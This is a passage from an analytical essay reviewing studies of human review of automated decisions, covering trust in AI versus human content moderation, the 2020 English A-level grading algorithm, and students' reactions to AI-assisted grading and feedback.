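Green's next premise is that people can't oversee these systems because they defer to bad advice, override good advice, and often do no better when given an explanation of the advice. The experiments with Greek teachers and trained tutors partly support him. But "can't" is too strong as a general claim, since people working with an AI did outperform it on tasks that people were already better at, and radiologists made good use of patient histories that the AI lacked. Green's premise is most convincing for the usual arrangement, in which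 a busy person sees the machine's answer first and has little information that the machine lacks.

Green then argues that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems, because an agency that would hesitate to let an unreliable algorithm decide can adopt it once a person is nominally in charge. This is plausible, and vendors advertise human review as a reason to buy. But it is the hardest premise to test, because nobody knows how many schools would have rejected their software if no reviewer had been available.

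The last premise is that if the reviewer has the final say, the vendor and the managers who bought the system can blame her for its mistakes, even if they gave her an hour to review 200 scripts. A company that leaves every decision to its customers can blame them, as Gaggle's chief executive did after the arrest in Tennessee.

Green concludes that institutions, not individual reviewers, should carry the burden. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show with evidence that using it is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and then submit its case to public review.

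A reviewer does more than catch errors. She can give reasons, listen to the student and answer questions about her decision. Newby's lawyers could challenge the decision partly because an email from his professor showed that nobody had properly judged the case. Oversight rules can also expose a sham review. Under the European guidelines, the lecturer's 200 clicks give the university no legal protection, so a person's signature is not always enough to satisfy the law.

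This reply is a good reason to keep the reviewer, but Green doesn't propose removing her, and the reply does little to answer his demand for evidence. A student can question the lecturer about a mark only if she suspects a problem, and a lecturer who never opened the essay can't give reasons for the mark. A university could meet much of Green's demand cheaply by adding some deliberately wrong marks to a trial batch, as Goulas and colleagues did, and counting how many its lecturers correct. None of the rules described here specifically requires that test.

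## When people accept automated removal or flagging of content

The fifth premise of the argument for human review is that people who know about the review have good reason to trust the outcome. If a university plants wrong marks in a trial batch and its lecturers correct nearly all of them, its students have good reason to trust their marks, but they may trust them no more than before. Students elsewhere may trust marks that nobody has checked. Experiments can show what leads people to trust or accept a decision, and so whether they are likely to trust a review that works, but they can't settle whether a reason for trust is good.

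Most of the relevant experiments used adults and social media. Participants read a stranger's post, learned that a person or an automated system had flagged, removed or kept it, and rated the decision. *Human vs. Machine*, a summary of three of these experiments by Unitary, a company that sells moderation software, warns that all three asked bystanders, who don't have the emotional reaction of someone whose own post was removed.

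The pupil with the monster story has more at stake than a participant in an online survey, who can forget about a deleted comment within a minute. She wrote the story, she can't take her schoolwork to another platform, and the flag sends an email to a teacher she sees every day. Her classmates and their parents are more like the participants, since they hear about a flag on someone else's work and decide whether it sounds fair. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what a school community would tolerate than of what the flagged pupil would.

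### Two older findings about machine advice

Research on forecasts and estimates has produced two findings that seem to contradict each other. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants made forecasts, such as how well business students would do on their course, then chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person.

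The same three researchers found a partial remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). People were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the allowed adjustment made little difference.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, asked people to estimate quantities such as the weight of a person in a photograph, and gave them numerical advice. People moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. This preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgment, and experienced forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight.

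The two results are compatible, because Logg and her colleagues' participants mostly hadn't seen the algorithm fail. Most people in the moderation experiments haven't either, since they see only a decision or two. A class whose chatbot has wrongly flagged three monster stories since September is more like the people who saw the model make mistakes. A school should therefore be cautious about drawing reassurance from an experiment in which people trusted an AI moderator that was new to them.

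Wang (2023), in *Factors related to user perceptions of artificial intelligence (AI)-based content moderation*, analysed survey answers from 4,562 people in a nationally representative American panel and found a similar pattern. People who were more familiar with AI moderation saw it less favourably. They may have learned how often it goes wrong, but people who resent moderation may also be more likely to read about it, and a survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

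### Whether people care who decided

Molina and Sundar (2022), in *When AI moderates online content*, showed 676 people a post that might contain hate speech or suicidal thoughts. They told each person that an AI, a human or both had classified the post, and that it was "flagged" or "not flagged". They varied the source and the result separately, so the same decision on the same post could be attributed to any of the three sources.

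*Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (Molina and Sundar, 2022) found that, on average, people trusted AI moderators as much as human ones. But their trust depended on which of two beliefs came to mind: the positive machine heuristic, that machines are more accurate and precise than people, or the negative machine heuristic, that machines can't make nuanced subjective judgments.

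An average can hide this kind of disagreement. Suppose half of a class rates its trust in the filter at 6 out of 10 because computers don't have favourites, and the other half rates it at 2 because computers don't understand stories. The class average is 4. If every pupil rates their trust in the teacher at 4, the averages for the filter and the teacher will be the same, even though no pupil trusts the two equally.

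The researchers measured these beliefs rather than assigning them, so it is unclear whether the beliefs led people to trust the AI. People who had already decided to trust it might then have said that machines are accurate. In the second paper, individual differences relating to trust helped predict which belief people applied, which suggests that the beliefs partly reflect the person. Molina told Penn State that she would prefer people to match their trust to what the technology can do, as Lee and See had urged almost twenty years earlier.

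Wang and Kim (2023), in *Content Moderation on Social Media*, ran a similar experiment with 478 people on the removal of hate speech. Trust and acceptance generally did not depend on whether an AI, a human or both had removed the post.

By contrast, researchers in Vienna found that people trusted human moderators more than AI overall, as Barr reports in the University of Vienna's summary. The researchers gave a representative sample of 572 Austrian internet users aged 18 to 69 descriptions of moderated comments that varied the kind of comment, the moderator, the action and whether it came with an explanation. Participants' political identity and attitudes to censorship also affected which kinds of moderation they preferred.

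The difference could be national, or it could come from how the researchers recruited participants. Molina and Sundar used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and its workers may be unusually comfortable with software. Nobody has run the same experiment in both countries, so both explanations are guesses.

Human review can also be done by different kinds of people. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 American Facebook users four decisions each on real posts. The verdicts were made up, as were the decision-makers, who were described as a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of ordinary users. Participants rated the decision-maker's legitimacy, roughly how far they accepted its authority, on five questions combined into a scale 20 points wide.

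The expert panel scored 1.8 points higher than the algorithm and 1.7 higher than the jury. The algorithm scored 0.8 lower than the contractor, but that difference could easily be due to chance. *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025, *PNAS Nexus*) reports the same preference for experts among 3,000 Americans who rated hypothetical panels. Panels of ordinary people were rated higher when they were larger, politically balanced, knowledgeable and able to discuss the case, and the best-designed ones were rated about as highly as experts.

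| Study | People | Who supposedly decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molina and Sundar | 676 | AI, human or both | AI trusted as much as humans on average |
| Wang and Kim | 478 | AI, human or both | No general difference |
| Vienna study | 572 | AI or human | Humans trusted more |
| Pan and colleagues | 93 | Algorithm, contractor, experts or user jury | Experts above algorithm and jury |
| Martel and colleagues | 3,000 | Algorithm, experts or lay panels | Experts above both, unless the lay panel was well designed |

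Pan and colleagues found no difference between the algorithm and the contractors, but this doesn't prove that people see the two as equal. Given the uncertainty in the comparison, the algorithm could be about two points worse, which is as large as the expert panel's advantage.

Gaggle's reviewers are more like the contractors in Pan and colleagues' study than the experts. When asked which of the four moderation processes was least impartial, 46% of participants named the contractor and 13% the algorithm. Many worried that a contractor, working alone, would apply personal views or carry out the platform's agenda. A vendor that advertises its human reviewers may therefore ease parents' worries about the software's poor judgment but give them a new worry about bias. A school's own safeguarding lead might get some of the trust that people give experts, though none of these studies asked about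 one.

### Agreement with the decision

In Pan and colleagues' experiment, participants' ratings of legitimacy depended much more on whether they agreed with the decision than on who made it. Each step toward agreement on a five-point scale was associated with a rating about 1.9 points higher. The difference between strong disagreement and strong agreement was about 7.4 points, four times the gap between the algorithm and the expert panel. Agreement alone explained 27% of the variation in the ratings.

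The pattern was much the same when the researchers analysed each of the five questions separately, including whether the decision-maker could be trusted and whether Facebook should keep using it. The result therefore doesn't come just from the question about how satisfied people were with the way the decision-maker had handled the case, where someone who agrees with a verdict will naturally be satisfied. A more serious limitation is that Pan and colleagues deliberately picked posts that divided people, so agreement varied a great deal. If they had used spam, nearly everyone would have agreed with removing it, and agreement could have explained much less.

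Governments and courts value legitimacy because it helps people accept decisions they dislike. Pan and colleagues found no sign that any of the four decision-makers was particularly good at winning that acceptance. Participants rated the expert panel higher than the algorithm by about the same amount whether or not they agreed with the verdict. This difference was about as large as the effect of one step on the agreement scale, so participants who disagreed strongly with a panel rated it about as highly as an algorithm they disagreed with only somewhat.

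The participants also seem to have used the verdicts to judge the decision-makers in general. When Pan and colleagues asked at the end which of the four was the most trustworthy, many people argued from the examples they had just seen, even though the verdicts were random. Someone who saw an algorithm make two sensible decisions, or a jury make a silly one, took that as evidence about algorithms or juries. Pupils have little choice but to do the same, because the few flags they hear about are their only evidence.

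*Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared how an AI system, professional moderators and users judged ten real comments from the website of AOL, an American news portal. The comments involved violence, the exposure of private information, hate speech, sexual content or personal attacks. OpenWeb, the company that runs the comment section, supplied its AI system's first decision and its moderators' final one. It also asked 863 registered users what should happen to each comment, without telling them what the AI or the moderators had decided.

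The users would have kept the comments up 66% of the time. The AI had published seven of the ten comments while passing them to a human for checking, and the professionals kept only five up. The users' choices matched the AI's 65% of the time and the professionals' 54%.

Much of that gap arises because users and the AI were similarly lenient. If each had approved comments at random, at their actual rates, they would still have agreed on 56% of decisions, because both approved most comments. Users and professionals would have agreed on 50%. Users therefore agreed with the AI only about 8 percentage points more often than chance, and with professionals about 4 points more often, so agreement was weak in both cases. Users and the AI approved similar shares of comments, but often different ones.

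The reasons people gave help explain why the professionals were stricter. In 35% of the decisions to keep a comment, users said it was toxic but not toxic enough to justify removal. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Who should moderate 'toxic' online content* concludes that noticing a violation is separate from choosing what to do about it. A parent could likewise agree that a story is violent, and that the flag is therefore accurate, but still object to the phone call.

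Barnoy measured agreement, not trust, and he warns against treating agreement as proof that the AI was more accurate or legitimate. His study used only two comments in each category, and users saw them without the thread or the article. But combined with Pan and colleagues' result, his result raises a problem for the idea that human review earns trust. In this comment section, professional review replaced decisions that users mostly agreed with with decisions they agreed with less often. If agreement also drives acceptance there, the review would have made moderation less acceptable to users, even if the professionals applied the rules correctly.

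In a school, human review could raise or lower pupils' trust in automated flagging. When a teacher withdraws a false flag, the pupil might trust the system more because she agrees with the result, provided she knows that the flag existed and that a person withdrew it. A teacher who upholds a flag on a message about self-harm may be right and still leave the pupil furious. Schools therefore shouldn't judge reviewers by how many pupils accept their decisions, because that would reward reviewers for withdrawing flags they should uphold.

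### Ambiguous messages

Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues (2022), in *Shall AI moderators be made visible?*, tested moderation in a more realistic setting. They built a simulated social network for sharing pictures of food, where the other users were bots, and told 397 participants that they were trying out a new platform. Over two days, participants saw comments that harassed someone, either plainly or ambiguously, with a notice that the comment had been flagged. The notice identified the source of the flag as an automated system or other users, or gave no source.

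According to Cornell University's account on Newswise, when the harassment was clear, people trusted the decision about equally whoever had made it. When it was ambiguous, they trusted the AI's decision less and were more doubtful that the system was accountable, meaning that it acted in the interest of all users. But according to Unitary's summary, people trusted the AI's decisions less than other users' decisions in general, and only their doubts about accountability depended on ambiguity. In both accounts, people doubted the AI's accountability more only when the harassment was ambiguous, so that finding is safer.

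The experiment compared a machine with other users who clicked a button to report a comment. No participant was told that a trained moderator had read anything. The result therefore shows that people would rather rely on a crowd than a machine when a comment's wording is unclear, but it doesn't show that a professional reviewer would reassure them.

The doubt seems reasonable, because software is worse at detecting indirect insults than slurs, and many cases in schools are unclear. Milosevic and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence based cyberbullying interventions from youth perspective*, explain that cyberbullying typically involves repetition and an imbalance of power between the children, which is harder to establish online. For example, "Nice shoes" could be a compliment or one of forty similar messages sent to a child that month. Neither a filter nor a human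 reviewer can tell which from that message alone.

Barnoy's ten comments also loosely fit this pattern, though they are too few to do more than illustrate it. The AI and the professionals agreed on every comment involving violence or a personal attack but disagreed on both examples of hate speech, and users split almost evenly over one of those. Only Ozanne and colleagues' experiment supports the finding that ambiguity makes people doubt an AI in particular.

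If this finding holds in schools, its practical effect is larger than it looks, because people rarely dispute clear cases. The flags discussed at a parents' evening will mostly be ambiguous ones, where people are most likely to distrust a machine and where someone who knows the children can help most.

### When the post is one's own

Most evidence about people whose posts are removed comes from their behaviour. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) followed 9.3 million users of Reddit, a network of discussion forums, after nearly 11.8 million removals between 2021 and 2025. Each removal came with a public message addressed to the user. The researchers used the senders' usernames to sort them into bots, individual moderators and "modteam" accounts shared by a forum's moderators.

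They looked at two things that might follow a removal. A sharp fall in posting counted as self-censorship, and an unusually high rate of further removals counted as resistance. The researchers turned each into a probability and defined compliance as the absence of both:

P(compliance) = (1 − P(self-censorship)) × (1 − P(resistance))

People were most likely to comply after a bot removed their post. The average probability of compliance was 0.078 higher after a bot's message than after one from a modteam account, and 0.045 higher than after one from an individual moderator. People also withdrew least after a bot's message and most after a modteam's. Resistance differed negligibly, because most people never had another post removed.

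Zhou and colleagues suggest that people see a bot as applying a rule and a person as passing judgment. They suspect that the modteam account does worst because it is unclear whether it is a person or a machine, which may make an appeal feel hopeless. These explanations are interpretations, since the researchers saw only what people did.

The comparison is also unfair because the bots handled a different mix of violations. About 55% of their messages concerned the user's account, for example because it was too new to post, compared with 18% of the modteams' and 15% of individual moderators'. A person whose account is too new can wait a week and has little reason to take offense. The bots' advantage appeared within every kind of violation, and was larger for harmful or illegal content than for formatting mistakes. But bots probably also handle the clearer cases of each kind, and a clear case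 may be easier to accept.

Most people seem to have kept posting about as often after a removal as before. The researchers' formula gives someone whose posting rate doesn't change a self-censorship probability of about 0.065, and the averages ranged from 0.081 for formatting violations to 0.145 for harmful or illegal content.

Under the study's definition, users can also comply without accepting the removal. A user who thinks the removal was senseless, rewords the post to get past the bot and carries on as usual counts as complying. So would a pupil who followed Skill Struck's advice and replaced "monster" with "creature" but couldn't take the filter seriously. The study is good evidence that automated removal doesn't drive most people away, but weak evidence that they trust it.

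Pupils who know that software monitors them may also censor themselves in ways that counts of posts don't measure. A pupil has to do her homework, so she will keep typing in her school account, but she may stop writing about anything that matters to her. The Lawrence students who ask each other whether an email will get "Gaggled" still send emails.

### Explanations

The evidence that explaining a removal makes people more willing to accept it is patchy. Wang and Kim gave some participants a reason for the removal and others none. Participants who got an explanation found a removal by a human and an AI together more trustworthy than the same removal by a human alone, and this made them more willing to accept it. But the effect appeared only when the hate speech targeted Muslims, not when it targeted gay people.

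An effect that depends on a particular moderator, an explanation and a particular target is fragile. The researchers looked at several combinations, and one of them could show an effect by chance. Even if the effect is real, nobody knows whether it would extend to bullying in a school chat.

In Molina and Sundar's experiment, some participants saw a list of words that the system used to classify posts. Unitary reports that this kind of transparency was associated with more trust and a stronger feeling of understanding the system. But people can feel they understand a system better than they do. A pupil who sees "blood" on the list knows why the filter flagged her story, but she can't learn from the list whether the filter usually judges stories correctly.

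In the Reddit data, the wording of a message seems to matter, and more explanation isn't always better. Zhou and colleagues used software to measure the style of each message and compared it with what users did next. Longer, more elaborate messages were associated with more resistance, especially after harmful or illegal content, where the relationship was almost five times as steep as for account problems. Messages with step-by-step reasoning were associated with less resistance to formatting rules, but more resistance when the problem was the user's account. Zhou and colleagues conclude that giving reasons works when users can see what to correct.

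Moderators might also write longer messages to people who already seem likely to offend again, in which case the length would not be the cause of the reoffending. Only 33 of the 480 combinations of style and circumstance tested passed the correction for multiple testing. These results support only modest advice for schools. "Your message contained a phone number, so take it out and send it again" will probably be received better than a long message about community values.

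A worse problem is that explanations can also lead people to accept wrong decisions. In Chen and colleagues' study, written reasons led tutors to accept more of the AI's verdicts, including wrong ones. If pupils respond in the same way, a fluent explanation will help a school defend a false flag as effectively as a true one. None of the moderation experiments tested this, because the researchers asked whether people trusted a decision without establishing which decisions deserved trust.

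### Having a say

Molina and Sundar tested what they call interactive transparency by letting one group of participants see the system's word list and suggest words to add. People who did this trusted the AI as much as a human editor, according to Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content*. The researchers attribute the increased trust to a greater sense of agency, the feeling that one's actions make a difference.

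Dietvorst and his colleagues found something similar with forecasts, where people would use a flawed model if they could adjust it a little. For moderation, though, the finding comes from a single experiment with strangers' posts. The two kinds of control also differ, because adjusting a forecast changes that forecast immediately, while suggesting a word might change how the system treats somebody else's message later, or might change nothing.

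A school could make this kind of participation worthwhile by having a teacher show a class ten invented messages, ask which ones the filter should flag, and send the results to the vendor. Pupils know slang that vendors don't, and could presumably have told Sown To Grow about some of it before their teachers did. If the filter improved, the pupils would trust it more, and with good reason. The drawback is that pupils who learn which words trigger an alert can also work out which words to use to avoid one.

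The feeling of agency may not depend on any improvement to the filter. Molina and Sundar measured trust after people had offered suggestions, not after they had learned what happened to those suggestions. A vendor could therefore gain trust by inviting suggestions and then ignoring them. People might eventually notice, but until they did, they would trust the school's filter more even though it wrongly flagged just as much content.

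Suggesting words is also a weaker right than an appeal. The pupil with the monster story would get little comfort from proposing that "monster" come off the list, because she wants somebody to look at her story and say that it's fine. None of these experiments gave people a decision about themselves and let some of them contest it, although schools promise that kind of voice when they say a person checks the result.

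### A label that says a person checked

In a hypothetical example, two schools tell pupils that "a member of staff has reviewed this flag". At the first school, staff read the flagged messages and withdraw 20 of 50 flags a month. At the second, they approve all 50 without opening the messages. If the statement raises trust equally among pupils whose flags remain, the second school gains trust it doesn't deserve, and the first gains no extra trust from reading the messages.

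In Molina and Sundar's study, the post and the decision stayed the same whether the label named an AI or an AI and a human together. The labels were made up, and no human had examined the decision in either case. Unitary reports that people trusted the system more when the label named both. If so, mentioning human involvement can raise trust even when no human has influenced the decision.

Other evidence for this is thin. Wang and Kim's gain for joint removal was over removal by a human alone, so it doesn't show the effect of adding a human's name to an AI's. Unitary also reports that Pan and colleagues' participants saw algorithmic moderation as more legitimate with human oversight, but none of the four decision-makers in that experiment was an algorithm with a human overseer. Of the 28 people who found the algorithm the most trustworthy, three (11%) made this conditional on checks and balances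 and two (7%) on appeal to a human.

No published experiment seems to directly compare a real review with a token one under the same label. Researchers could easily run one by taking a set of flags on pupils' writing, some of them wrong, and having teachers properly review half of the set and leave the other half unreviewed. They would then show people the results from one half or the other, with or without a line saying that a person had checked them. If trust rose with the line and not with the quality of the results, the fifth premise would be seriously undermined, because people's trust would not depend on whether review works.

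A third version of the notice could give people figures to judge by: "Staff reviewed 50 flags last month and withdrew 20." This might well lower trust in the filter, since it shows that two in five of the reviewed flags were wrong. But it would give pupils a better reason to trust the review, and the school that left its flags untouched couldn't honestly make the same statement.

Some organisations recommend labels even though no such test has been done. ADL is an American group that campaigns against antisemitism and hate. Its design guide, *Automated Moderation Usage Indicator*, advises platforms to show users, before they report a post, whether software, a person or both will review it. ADL expects this to build confidence in reporting. Honesty is a good enough reason to tell people who will read their report, whether or not it makes them more confident.

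A label can also discourage people from flagging content themselves. Bhandari, Ozanne and colleagues, in *Do You Care Who Flagged This Post?*, found that when people could see who or what had moderated one harassing comment, they were less likely to flag a later one that nobody had moderated. The researchers presume that people thought their help wasn't needed. This matters in schools because the filter misses some threats, and classmates may be the only ones who see them. A notice reading "monitored by AI and reviewed by staff" could lead a worried friend to assume that staff already know.

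Human review can also distress the reviewers. Sundar told Penn State that there is an ethical case for automating moderation, because it spares people from reading hateful and violent material all day. A school has a reason to ask a reviewer to read this material if she catches mistakes. If she has no time to change anything and is there mainly so that the notice can mention a person, the school is exposing her to distressing messages for the sake of a line in the notice.

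## When students accept automated grades and feedback

Unlike the bystanders in most of the moderation experiments, a student who gets an automated grade can ask for a regrade, complain or let it stand. Researchers can therefore compare what students say about automated grades with what they do when they get them, and the two don't always match.

### England's A-level results in 2020

The largest public rejection of automated grades probably came in the summer of 2020, and it took four days. The pandemic had stopped that year's A-levels, the exams that most English university offers depend on. Regulators in all four UK nations replaced exams with approaches that used statistical models, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Securing public confidence in algorithms*.

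In England, Ofqual's algorithm combined teachers' assessments of their pupils with each school's past results. *The algorithm will screw you*, a study of how Twitter users assigned blame for the results, reports that the algorithm put 35.6% of results one grade below the teacher's assessment, 3.3% two grades below and 0.2% three grades below, or 39.1% in all. The study describes these as shares of students, but they are probably shares of grades, in which case more than 39% of students had at least one grade lowered. If every student took three A-levels and the reductions were random, the figure would be about 77% (1 − 0.609³). The reductions were not random, so the real figure was probably lower.

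Students got these grades on 13 August 2020. The government first defended the algorithm as a check on grade inflation, but on 17 August it gave way to the outcry and used the teachers' grades instead. The Royal Statistical Society gives a more technical reason in *RSS welcomes publication of OSR review*, saying that regulators had to abandon their algorithms because of "significant inconsistencies" in the results. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm", and the head of Ofqual resigned, according to *Critical reflections on three popular computational linguistic approaches to examine Twitter discourses*.

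People may have objected to automation, to the grades themselves or to being judged by their school's record. The reversal doesn't show us which, because the teachers' grades were higher as well as being decided by people. But automation alone seems a weak explanation, because a pupil who lost her university place would probably have been just as upset if officials had applied the same formula by hand.

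The grades clearly mattered. *Complex systems perspective in assessing risks in artificial intelligence* notes that the share of grades at A and above rose. Students did well compared with earlier years, but worse than they had been led to expect, and they seem to have cared about the gap between their grades and their expectations. This is understandable, since a university offer depends on a student's own grades, not the national average.

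The use of school records gave students a good argument against their grades as well as a grievance. Suppose a physics teacher thinks a pupil deserves an A, but nobody at the school has got better than a B in years. A formula that relies on the school's record will tend to lower the pupil's grade, however good she is, and she has no exam script to challenge it with because there was no exam. Research Live's *Statistics regulator to review exam results models* reports that critics said the system penalised pupils at historically lower-performing schools.

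*Complex systems perspective* adds that the algorithm left out subjects with too few students for statistical analysis, so those students kept their teachers' predictions. Private schools gained most from the rise in top grades and disadvantaged areas suffered most from the cuts. Private schools tend to have small classes, so the exemption may be part of the reason. (*Critical reflections* mentions a report that found no bias in the grading, but also cites evidence that the algorithm favoured better-off students.)

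People probably got angry because they had lost grades, and others probably thought the anger was justified because the system used school records. A pupil who received the A she expected could still object to a system that gave her neighbour a B because of who had been in the same classroom three years earlier.

### When the decision hurts the person judged

Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, varied the outcome and the decision-maker separately, which did not happen in the events of 2020. They ran six experiments with 2,794 participants in all. In the first, 177 undergraduates in Asia each imagined being an intern in a dispute with another intern over credit for a project. A human resources manager or an AI system settled the dispute, and the participant got either the credit and a job offer or neither. In the second, 421 Americans imagined a similar dispute over a bonus.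 Participants rated the decision-maker's fairness from 1 to 7.

| | Internship dispute | Bonus dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness points a human lost by deciding against the participant | 1.84 | 2.35 |
| Fairness points an AI lost by doing the same | 0.89 | 1.51 |
| AI's lead over the human after an unfavourable decision | 0.72 | 0.53 |

Participants who received an unfavourable decision rated the decision-maker lower, but the drop was smaller for the AI than for the human. Those who received a favourable decision rated the human slightly higher than the AI, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The outcome mattered more than who made the decision, which is consistent with Pan and colleagues' findings on agreement with moderation decisions.

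Choi and Chao explain this with fairness heuristic theory, according to which people use a general impression of fairness as a shortcut when deciding whether to cooperate with an organisation. People who get the bonus have little reason to ask how the decision was made, but those who don't get it start to wonder whether the manager disliked them, which is harder to suspect of a machine. Participants who thought the decision-maker fairer were also more willing to accept the decision and stay committed to the company.

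In two further experiments involving a driver who had caused an accident while speeding, the AI had an advantage only when the company fired him, not when it suspended him for three months or let him off. People may therefore prefer to hear bad news from an AI only when the news is severe.

In another experiment, students actually practised a task, clicking on dots as they appeared on a screen. They were then told that an AI or a research assistant had judged their practice unsatisfactory, and they had to do five more rounds. Those told that an AI had judged them thought the judgment fairer than those told it was a research assistant, apparently because they saw the AI as less emotional. Students who thought the judgment fairer also scored higher in the final round. But they rated its fairness after that round, so a good score may have made them rate it more generously. The link doesn't show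 that being judged by an AI made anyone perform better.

In the last experiment, some participants who had lost out on a bonus were warned that an AI can learn to copy the biases of human managers. Choi and Chao conclude that this warning removed the AI's advantage. However, their statistical coding compares each group with the average of all three groups, not with the human manager. When the figures are converted into direct comparisons, the AI is about 0.29 points ahead of the manager without the warning and about 0.16 ahead with it. The warning seems to have roughly halved the advantage, though that reduction is uncertain.

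Students in 2020 took bad news from an algorithm less well than this evidence would predict. But Choi and Chao's AI looked at the facts of the participant's own case, whereas Ofqual's algorithm openly used other people's results. It is much harder to see a machine as impartial when it has studied your school than when it has supposedly studied your file. The students of 2020 also had competing assessments from teachers who knew them, and newspapers were full of reasons to think the algorithm unfair.

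If Choi and Chao's result carries over to ordinary grading, it should worry schools. Greek teachers were slower to correct a harsh mark when they thought it came from an AI. If students are also more willing to accept a harsh mark from an AI, a grade that is too low could go unchallenged by both the teacher and the student, the two people most likely to object.

### What students say about AI grades

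Students who compare AI grading with human grading often like both. In *Humanizing AI Grading*, Riahi, Storozhevykh and Cateté (2026) surveyed 27 undergraduates whose programming projects teaching assistants had already graded and commented on. The researchers had ChatGPT grade the same projects using the same rubric, then showed the students its version. On a five-point scale, the students rated the AI's grading 4.2 for fairness and 4.03 for trust.

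When the survey asked students to compare the two, 60% said the assistants' feedback was fairer and 55% trusted it more, but 57% found the AI's feedback clearer. A student can call both graders fair and still prefer one without contradiction. But the sample was so small that a few students could change these results. The 55% represents about 15 students, and it would no longer be a majority if two of them changed their minds.

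The students' comments are more informative than the percentages because they show that some students were judging accuracy and others the outcome. One student liked the AI because it pointed to specific lines of code when it took off points. Another said that it had marked features as missing that were in the project and had given the project 29 out of 68. A third preferred the AI partly because it gave a higher score, and a fourth called the human assistant fairer for correctly noticing that the code had no comments. The AI's grade did not count for any of them, because the human assistants' grades had already been given out.

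Students also differ in ways that averages don't show. In *Clusters of student perceptions of AI-assisted grading*, Bello (2026) surveyed 142 marketing undergraduates and sorted them into enthusiasts, pragmatists and skeptics. The groups differed in how willing they were to rely on AI feedback, how fair they thought algorithmic grading was and how much they expected the instructor to be involved. The labels are useful, but cluster analysis will divide people into groups even when their opinions differ only by degree, so a lecturer may not find three distinct groups in her seminar.

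### The same feedback before and after its source is revealed

A survey about "AI feedback" measures students' opinions of the feedback together with their reactions to the AI label. Researchers can separate the two by having students rate comments before and after learning who wrote them. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating Trust in AI, Human, and Co-produced Feedback Among Undergraduate Students* with psychology students at a British university and analysed answers from 82 of them.

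Each student saw three comments on an answer to a statistics exercise: one written by a teaching assistant, one written by the language model Claude, and one the researchers call co-produced, which was Claude's rewrite of the teaching assistant's comment. The table gives the students' average ratings out of 5 before and after they learned the source of each comment.

| | Assistant | Claude | Claude's rewrite of the assistant |
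|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3.17 → 3.25 | 4.12 → 4.03 | 4.03 → 3.99 |
| Objectivity | 3.31 → 3.39 | 4.11 → 4.01 | 4.07 → 4.08 |
| Genuineness | 3.19 → 3.32 | 4.11 → 3.67 | 3.82 → 3.84 |
| Credibility of the source (asked only afterwards) | 4.18 | 3.28 | 4.04 |

When students learned that Claude had written a comment, they rated it significantly less genuine, but not significantly less useful or objective. They still thought it more genuine than the assistant's. Although they preferred Claude's comments, they put the assistant first and Claude last when they rated how trustworthy, reliable and ethical the sources themselves were. A university could therefore use the same 82 students' answers to support a claim that its students trust AI or that they don't, depending on which question it chose.

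The comparison may have favored Claude. Each assistant graded about 30 students' work a week, and the researchers suspect that time pressure made the assistants' comments worse. The exercises also had one correct solution, which Claude received in advance. A human reader would have more chance to notice something the machine missed in an essay on the causes of a war.

The high rating for the joint comments doesn't quite show support for human review, because the human assistant wrote the comments first, the machine then rewrote them, and Zhang and colleagues describe no step in which the assistant checked the rewrite. Students still gave the pair almost as much credibility as the assistant alone. They may have assumed that a person had approved the final version, as people in the moderation experiments seem to have done when a label mentioned a human.

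Students were also bad at telling who had written what. Of the 82 students, 41 identified neither Claude's comment nor the rewrite, which is the number expected if all had picked at random. Only 32 identified Claude's comment, compared with 27 expected by chance. Those who had used AI in their education for longer did better.

The method comes from Nazaretsky and colleagues (2024), who compared only human and AI feedback. Zhang and colleagues report that 274 of the 457 students in that study (60%) identified the AI's feedback, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Those students preferred the human feedback. The results may be opposite because the human graders in the earlier study were better or had more time, so neither result necessarily shows a fixed student attitude to AI.

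### What students do with a grade they can contest

Students who distrust a real grade can ask for a regrade. Heinrich, Baily and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes*, counted these requests in four American undergraduate classes in 2023 and 2024. For each short-answer question, the instructor graded about ten randomly chosen answers and put them into a prompt as examples. GPT-4 then graded the rest. The 271 students wrote 3,080 answers, and the AI graded 88% of them.

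Nobody graded the same answer both ways, so the trials can't show how often GPT-4 and the instructor would have disagreed about a particular student. Heinrich and colleagues instead measured how closely a grade tracked the student's performance on other questions, since marks given almost at random would have little relation to it. By this measure, the AI and the instructors were nearly the same overall. The differences were larger within single classes, where sometimes the AI's grades tracked other performance more closely and sometimes the instructors' did. In the class with the largest gap, a student whose other scores were one standard deviation higher gained about 5 percentage points more under one kind of grader than under the other.

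This is reassuring about the class as a whole, but less so for a student whose good answer was phrased oddly, because the average could hide a few serious misjudgments.

Students could ask for a human to regrade any answer, and did so for 1.41% of answers. The request rate was 0.93 percentage points higher for human grades than for AI grades. This implies rates of roughly 2.2% for human grades and 1.3% for AI grades, so students were about 70% more likely to contest a human grade, though the absolute difference is tiny, as Heinrich and colleagues say.

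It's unclear whether the students knew who had graded which answer, so this doesn't necessarily show that students in a real classroom are quicker to suspect a person than a machine, as Choi and Chao's result would suggest. They also had reasons not to contest even a wrong grade, since a regrade could lower the mark, and the researchers add that students at that university rarely contest grades anyway. Nobody requested a regrade on the grounds that a mark was too high. The only request that made much difference resulted from a person's error in copying the AI's output to the course website.

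Students called the feedback on their last test helpful about 60% of the time, and they were 2 percentage points more likely to do so if the instructor had graded at least one of the answers. Among students with lower scores on college entrance tests, the difference was 6 points. That is still modest, but if it is real, the students who most need a teacher's comments lose the most when they don't get them.

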